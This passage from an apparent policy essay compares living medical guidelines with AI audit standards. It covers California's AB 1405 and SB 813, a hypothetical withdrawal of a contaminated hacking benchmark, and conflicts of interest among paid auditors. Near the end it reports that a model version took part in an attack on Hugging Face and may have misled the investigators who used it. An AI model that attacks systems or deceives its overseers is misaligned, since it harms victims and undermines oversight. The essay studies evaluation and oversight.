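The committee behind an ordinary clinical guideline searches the research once, publishes its recommendations and stops work until someone commissions a new edition. In 2001 Paul Shekelle and colleagues checked 17 guidelines from the 1990s, all published by a US government agency, and estimated that half would be out of date after 5.8 years. In 2014 Laura Martínez García and colleagues reported that, of 113 individual recommendations from Spanish guidelines, about 14% needed updating within two years and 22% within four.

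By comparison, seven of the 22 pieces of advice (32%) in the AI Security Institute's 2024 guide needed changing within two years. The comparison is rough, because the sample is small and different people judged the advice, but evaluation advice seems to go out of date at least twice as fast as medical advice.

A long document also goes out of date sooner than its parts. If a guideline has 20 recommendations, and each has a 14% chance of needing an update within two years independently of the others, all 20 will still be sound only about 5% of the time. A committee that reopened the whole text for every change would never finish, so a living guideline treats each recommendation separately:

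- Staff search for new studies continually, often every week or month.
- They reopen a recommendation only if the new evidence could change its direction or its strength.
- A standing panel votes on that recommendation and leaves the others alone.
- The publisher numbers and dates each version and keeps the old ones, so that a reader can find out what the advice was on a given day.

The World Health Organization (WHO) revised its guideline on Covid drugs about once every three months. In June 2020 British researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among hospital patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. The WHO recommended steroids for severe cases 78 days later, in the guideline's first version. By November 2023 it had published 14 versions.

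One of its reversals resembles the auditor's problem. In September 2021 the panel recommended a pair of laboratory-made antibodies for some patients. A year later it recommended strongly against them, because laboratory tests showed that they barely worked on newer variants of the virus. The panel acted without waiting for new trials in patients, which would have taken many more months.

Published figures on cost are scarce, but the work is easy to estimate. Suppose a monthly search for one topic returns 500 records, and two people each spend a minute on every record and half an hour on each of the 20 that look relevant. Together they will spend about 37 hours each month before the panel meets, so a guideline with ten topics would keep more than two people busy full-time. This work continues for as long as the guideline is kept up to date. The US National Institutes of Health last updated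 its Covid treatment guidelines in February 2024 and took down the website that August. If the owner of a living standard for AI audits ran out of money, auditors might keep citing a text that looked current but was no longer being updated.

The WHO gave doctors advice on steroids within weeks, but there is little evidence on whether patients fare better under living guidelines than under ordinary ones. The WHO could revise its guidelines quickly only because other people were running large trials. AI evaluators have no comparable supply of evidence about real attacks, although they can find out quickly and with little effort that a test is broken.

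### Boards and codes for AI

The closest thing to a living standard for AI audits is probably AIUC-1, which covers AI agents and comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a firm that certifies agents and arranges insurance for them. The company says it revises the standard every quarter. At that pace, an outdated benchmark would stay in the text for about three months at most, compared with 22 months in the earlier example of a three-year syllabus. This is still slower than the WHO's method, because a fault found the day after a release has to wait for the next one. An insurer has a reason to revise well, since it loses money when it misjudges an agent, as Hartford did when it passed a bad boiler. But the company also sells the certificates, and customers may prefer a standard they can pass.

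Manheim and colleagues would give the task of revising standards to a permanent audit standards board. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB, which writes standards for auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. But a permanent board can still be slow. In 2003 the PCAOB adopted the profession's existing standards, including a version of the rule that auditors must write to a client's debtors. It asked in 2009 for comments on replacing the rule and adopted the replacement in September 2023. Accountants could tolerate a 14-year wait because letters to debtors work much as they did in 1939.

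Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Act, the European Commission's AI Office is to encourage reviews of such codes as standards emerge, but there is no fixed interval. The drafters of the code envisaged a review at least every two years, which is longer than most of the benchmarks lasted. They reduced the problem by asking signatories for "state-of-the-art" evaluations without naming the tests, so the duty changes with the field even if nobody edits the text. However, anyone enforcing that duty must establish what the state of the art was on a particular day, and competent evaluators may disagree.

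### California's two laws

California is the first U.S. state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, according to Mondaq. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 covers all auditors of a certain kind, and SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of independent verification organizations (IVOs), which the state will designate as qualified to assess AI systems.

Under CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows the safety framework it must publish under an earlier Californian law, SB 53, would probably qualify. The auditor in the earlier example might not have to register, because the hospital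 wants to know what a model can do, and compliance with state law doesn't depend on the answer.

Each registered auditor must file a standard operating procedure that names any standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The legislature lists ISO and NIST among the possible sources of standards but does not require auditors to use either. Auditors may redact trade secrets, and must correct the registry within 90 days of a change that makes the published information materially wrong.

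Most of the other duties concern conduct. Auditors may not review their own work or seek a job with the client during the audit, and they must keep their records for at least ten years. Their reports must describe the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in access, so the terms that Apollo accepted at OpenAI would have to appear in the report of a covered audit. The agency can strike off an auditor who breaks the law, after giving notice and a chance to correct the violation. The legislature asks only that auditors' methods follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones exist.

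SB 813 deals more directly with test methods. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant for IVO designation must tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. The agency judges the applicant's expertise, technical staff and independence, and must write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. At least 12 months after designation, and annually from then on, it must send the agency and the legislature a report summarising its standards and methods and describing changes in its governance or funding.

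The state therefore writes the criteria for choosing IVOs, while each IVO chooses its own tests. This fits the earlier finding that rules on independence last for decades while benchmarks last for months. An IVO can drop a broken benchmark the same day, but nobody else has to follow, and the legislature might not hear about it for a year. The agency must "regularly" review its criteria, but the law sets no interval.

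Legislators had considered more ambitious versions. In one, a new commission would have written the standards for assessing models. An analysis by the California Assembly describes a minimum tier based on legal requirements and an advanced tier based on emerging best practice. Under still earlier drafts, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer whose model had a certificate had taken reasonable care. A plaintiff could have rebutted the presumption, but it would have given developers some of the protection that a two-day minimum for elicitation would give a careless auditor. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive. SB 813 does not yet require anyone to undergo an audit, whereas Illinois has mandated them.

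### The governor's order and the November report

Newsom brought the deadlines forward on September 18. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) gives the agency until May 1, 2027 to publish its criteria for IVOs, eight months before the legal deadline, and until December 1, 2027 to open the registry, 13 months early. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029, so registration will be voluntary for about a year.

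He also asked for recommendations on stronger laws by November 16, giving the agency 59 days. Its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set mandatory baseline standards for every AI company and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters adds that the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licences of those that lost their independence or expertise. The state would set standards for safety, security and transparency with reference to national and international ones.

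In that arrangement, IVOs would presumably turn the state's general requirements into specific tests, much as they will choose their own methods under SB 813. The governor's announcement does not specify who would write the tests or decide that one had expired.

| Provision | Status | When |
|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes criteria for IVOs | Law, with an earlier date by executive order | May 1, 2027 (law: January 1, 2028) |
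| Registry of auditors opens | Law, with an earlier date by executive order | December 1, 2027 (law: January 1, 2029) |
| Only registered auditors may do covered audits | Law | January 1, 2029 |
| IVOs report on their methods | Law | Yearly, starting at least 12 months after designation |
| State baseline standards, mandatory testing and licences for IVOs | Proposal | Needs new legislation |

Legislators could introduce bills starting December 7. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut models down, which are different parts of the report. He could change the dates in Newsom's order, but not those in the two laws.

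### A contaminated test in a living process

None of these bodies has yet had to withdraw a test under its own rules, but the steps for doing so are predictable. For example, version 11 of a living standard might let auditors use a public set of 50 hacking exercises.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A researcher publishes transcripts in which two new models recite solutions to some of the exercises |
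| 4 | The weekly search finds the transcripts, and staff list the recommendations that rely on the exercises |
| 6 | Staff mark those recommendations "under review" and notify auditors |
| 7–21 | Two teams write 50 fresh exercises and run models on both sets |
| 24 | Staff decide that the results meet the threshold and send them to the panel |
| 31 | The panel votes, without a member whose company sells a rival test |
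| 35 | The publisher issues version 12 with its date, the reason for the change and the old text |

The third-week experiment is needed because reciting some answers doesn't prove that memory raised the scores. Suppose a new model solves 45 of the old exercises and 28 of the fresh ones. The gap is 34 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 18 to 50. The fresh exercises might simply be harder, so the teams also run a model whose training ended before the old set came out. It solves 20 old exercises and 19 fresh ones, which suggests that the two sets are about equally difficult and that the new model remembered answers.

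The panel should then ask what auditors use the exercises for, because the leak doesn't spoil every use. If a model fails an exercise despite having seen the solution, the failure is still evidence that it lacks the ability, assuming it was trying. An auditor checking a claim of inability can therefore keep relying on failures but must retest any success with fresh exercises. A security company that wants to buy a capable model can no longer rely on a high score, and neither can an evaluator comparing a new model with an older one that never saw the answers. Version 12 might amend the recommendation for the first use and withdraw those for the other two.

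A panel on AI audits should not rush to name a replacement when it drops a test. OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro lasted less than five months. The WHO panel needed only laboratory evidence to withdraw its recommendation of antibodies, and a panel on AI audits could likewise require less proof to drop a test than to add one. Auditors would sometimes have no approved test and would have to justify one of their own.

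Five weeks is optimistic for harder material. Mathematicians spent weeks on each FrontierMath problem, so a panel that suspected those problems had leaked would probably have to act on the recitations alone.

### Which version binds the auditor

Dated versions make it easy for a disciplinary board to check which rules existed when an auditor did her work, but harder to decide which ones she could have followed. If a standard changes every three months and an assessment takes four, as Apollo's at OpenAI did, the standard will change at least once during the work, and a third of the time it will change twice. An auditor who had to meet every new requirement could learn in the last week of an assessment that she should have run a different test in the first week.

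Accounting bodies usually give a new rule an effective date, so that it applies only to later audits. That is too lenient when a panel has found a test to be broken, because an auditor could go on using it for months with the board's approval. A sensible compromise would hold her to the version in force when she started, except that she would have to stop relying on a withdrawn test immediately. In the invented case, if she began on day 0 and signed her opinion on day 120, she could not cite high scores on the leaked exercises, but she wouldn't have to adopt any test the panel had added after she began.

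Opinions already signed are harder to deal with, because some will rest on the withdrawn test. The IAASB requires an auditor to consider acting on a new fact only if it would have changed her conclusion. The publisher could tell auditors which uses of the test are affected, so that an auditor who relied on a system's failing the test could leave her opinion unchanged.

California's list of what a report must contain does not explicitly include the version of the standard the auditor applied, though auditors could add it in one line. Auditors must keep their records for ten years. A standard that changes quarterly will have about 40 versions in that time, and a court may have to work out which one applied.

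### Who decides

A panel needs people who notice when a test stops working, and many of them work for developers. SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competition protects the panel from favouritism better than from weak standards, because companies have good reason to object to a method that favours a competitor's models but less reason to object to a rule that makes audits cheaper or shorter for all of them.

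The EU chose independence for its scientific panel on general-purpose AI. According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the panel has 60 members, at least 80% of them from the EU and associated European countries. It can trigger the Commission's investigative powers with an alert about a model, and the AI Act also asks it to help develop methods for evaluating such models. Independent members would be hard to find for a panel of people who had audited frontier models, because the field is small. AEF-1 and the paper by Brundage and colleagues already share authors, and Gillian Hadfield, one of four experts who advised on California's report, had proposed a scheme of licensed private regulators in 2023 with Jack Clark of Anthropic. Her expertise is the reason to consult her, but someone who helped invent a scheme may be slow to see its faults.

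Medical panels deal with conflicts of interest by having members declare their interests and abstain from votes that affect them. That would work for a member who sells a rival test, but not for an interest that most members share, such as a wish for more audits.

### Whether speed defeats deliberation

A panel that moves fast has less time to hear from people outside it. Nearly 1,000 participants spent just over nine months on the EU's code, while California's agency produced its recommendations in two months with four outside experts. Smaller evaluators and hospitals would struggle to comment on a standard that changed every quarter, but a large developer could pay someone to follow every meeting.

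Policymakers face the same choice in legislation. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) calls it an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. California responded with SB 53, which requires developers to disclose their practices and the evidence behind them, so that lawmakers can base later rules on more information. A living panel could also use the published frameworks as evidence, though they come from the companies under examination.

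Revising standards quickly also produces false alarms. Suppose a standard has 60 recommendations and staff review the evidence on each one every month. If misleading evidence crosses the threshold for reopening a recommendation in 2% of those reviews, the panel will reopen a sound recommendation about 14 times a year. Each mistaken change takes up every auditor's time and makes the next change less credible. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays real corrections, and nobody has the data to set it for AI evaluations.

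A standard's legal form also affects how quickly it can be revised. If California named a test in a regulation, its ordinary rule-making procedure would require at least 45 days for public comment before the agency could remove it, which is longer than the whole process in the invented example of the leaked exercises. A regulation requiring auditors to follow a panel's current list would avoid the delay, but it would give unelected panel members the power to change a legal duty overnight. Letting the panel withdraw tests immediately but add requirements only after consultation would limit that power without keeping broken tests in use.

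### Scholl's objection

Keller Scholl, a policy analyst, thinks the problem is who pays for the audits. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* argues against a proposal from Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813. Under that proposal, the government would set safety outcomes and license IVOs, and developers who chose to be certified would gain some protection from lawsuits. Scholl expects IVOs to compete for clients on speed and cost, so that each does the minimum the government will accept.

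Scholl's main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a rating could go to a more compliant agency. The government had certified these agencies too. Any penalty for an inaccurate rating would come years later and never threaten the firm, whereas a strict agency lost business immediately. Scholl adds that the buyer of a building usually wants a strict fire code, but some buyers of AI may prefer lenient auditors because other people would bear much of the harm.

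His point applies to the earlier example, in which a competent team takes ten days on average to find an ability. An IVO that tested for four days would be cheaper than one that tested for 20, and almost five times as likely to miss the ability and clear the model. An honest developer might still choose the four-day IVO to meet a launch date.

SB 813 reduces the problem only a little. A developer gains less from an audit than under Fathom's proposal, so it has less reason to shop for an easy one, but also less reason to hire an IVO. IVOs must summarise their methods every year, but the summaries need not include the number of days spent on each model. The November proposal would make the problem worse by forcing every developer into the audit market, unless the state adopted the report's suggestion that officials assign auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors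 are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, according to CalMatters. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has raised the same conflict of interest, Jefferson Public Radio reports.

Pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence than analogy. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much random assignment achieved alone. Repeating a pollution reading is also much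 easier than repeating an audit of a frontier model.

Scholl rejects random assignment as a fix for Fathom's idea, because IVOs that can't win clients have no reason to improve their methods. That follows only if winning clients is the sole reward. The state could give more assignments to IVOs that found more of the abilities examiners had planted in test models, so that one that found 80% received twice as much work as one that found 40%. IVOs would then compete to find planted abilities, though they would gradually learn to look for the kinds that examiners tend to plant, and examiners would have to keep changing them.

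The work would also need funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Developers sometimes supply the resources used to investigate them. TNW reports that METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although a version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

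If Scholl is right that competition pushes IVOs down to the legal minimum, that minimum matters more than any IVO's own methods. A state that set the minimum at four days and reviewed it "regularly" would get four-day audits until someone measured how much those audits missed.
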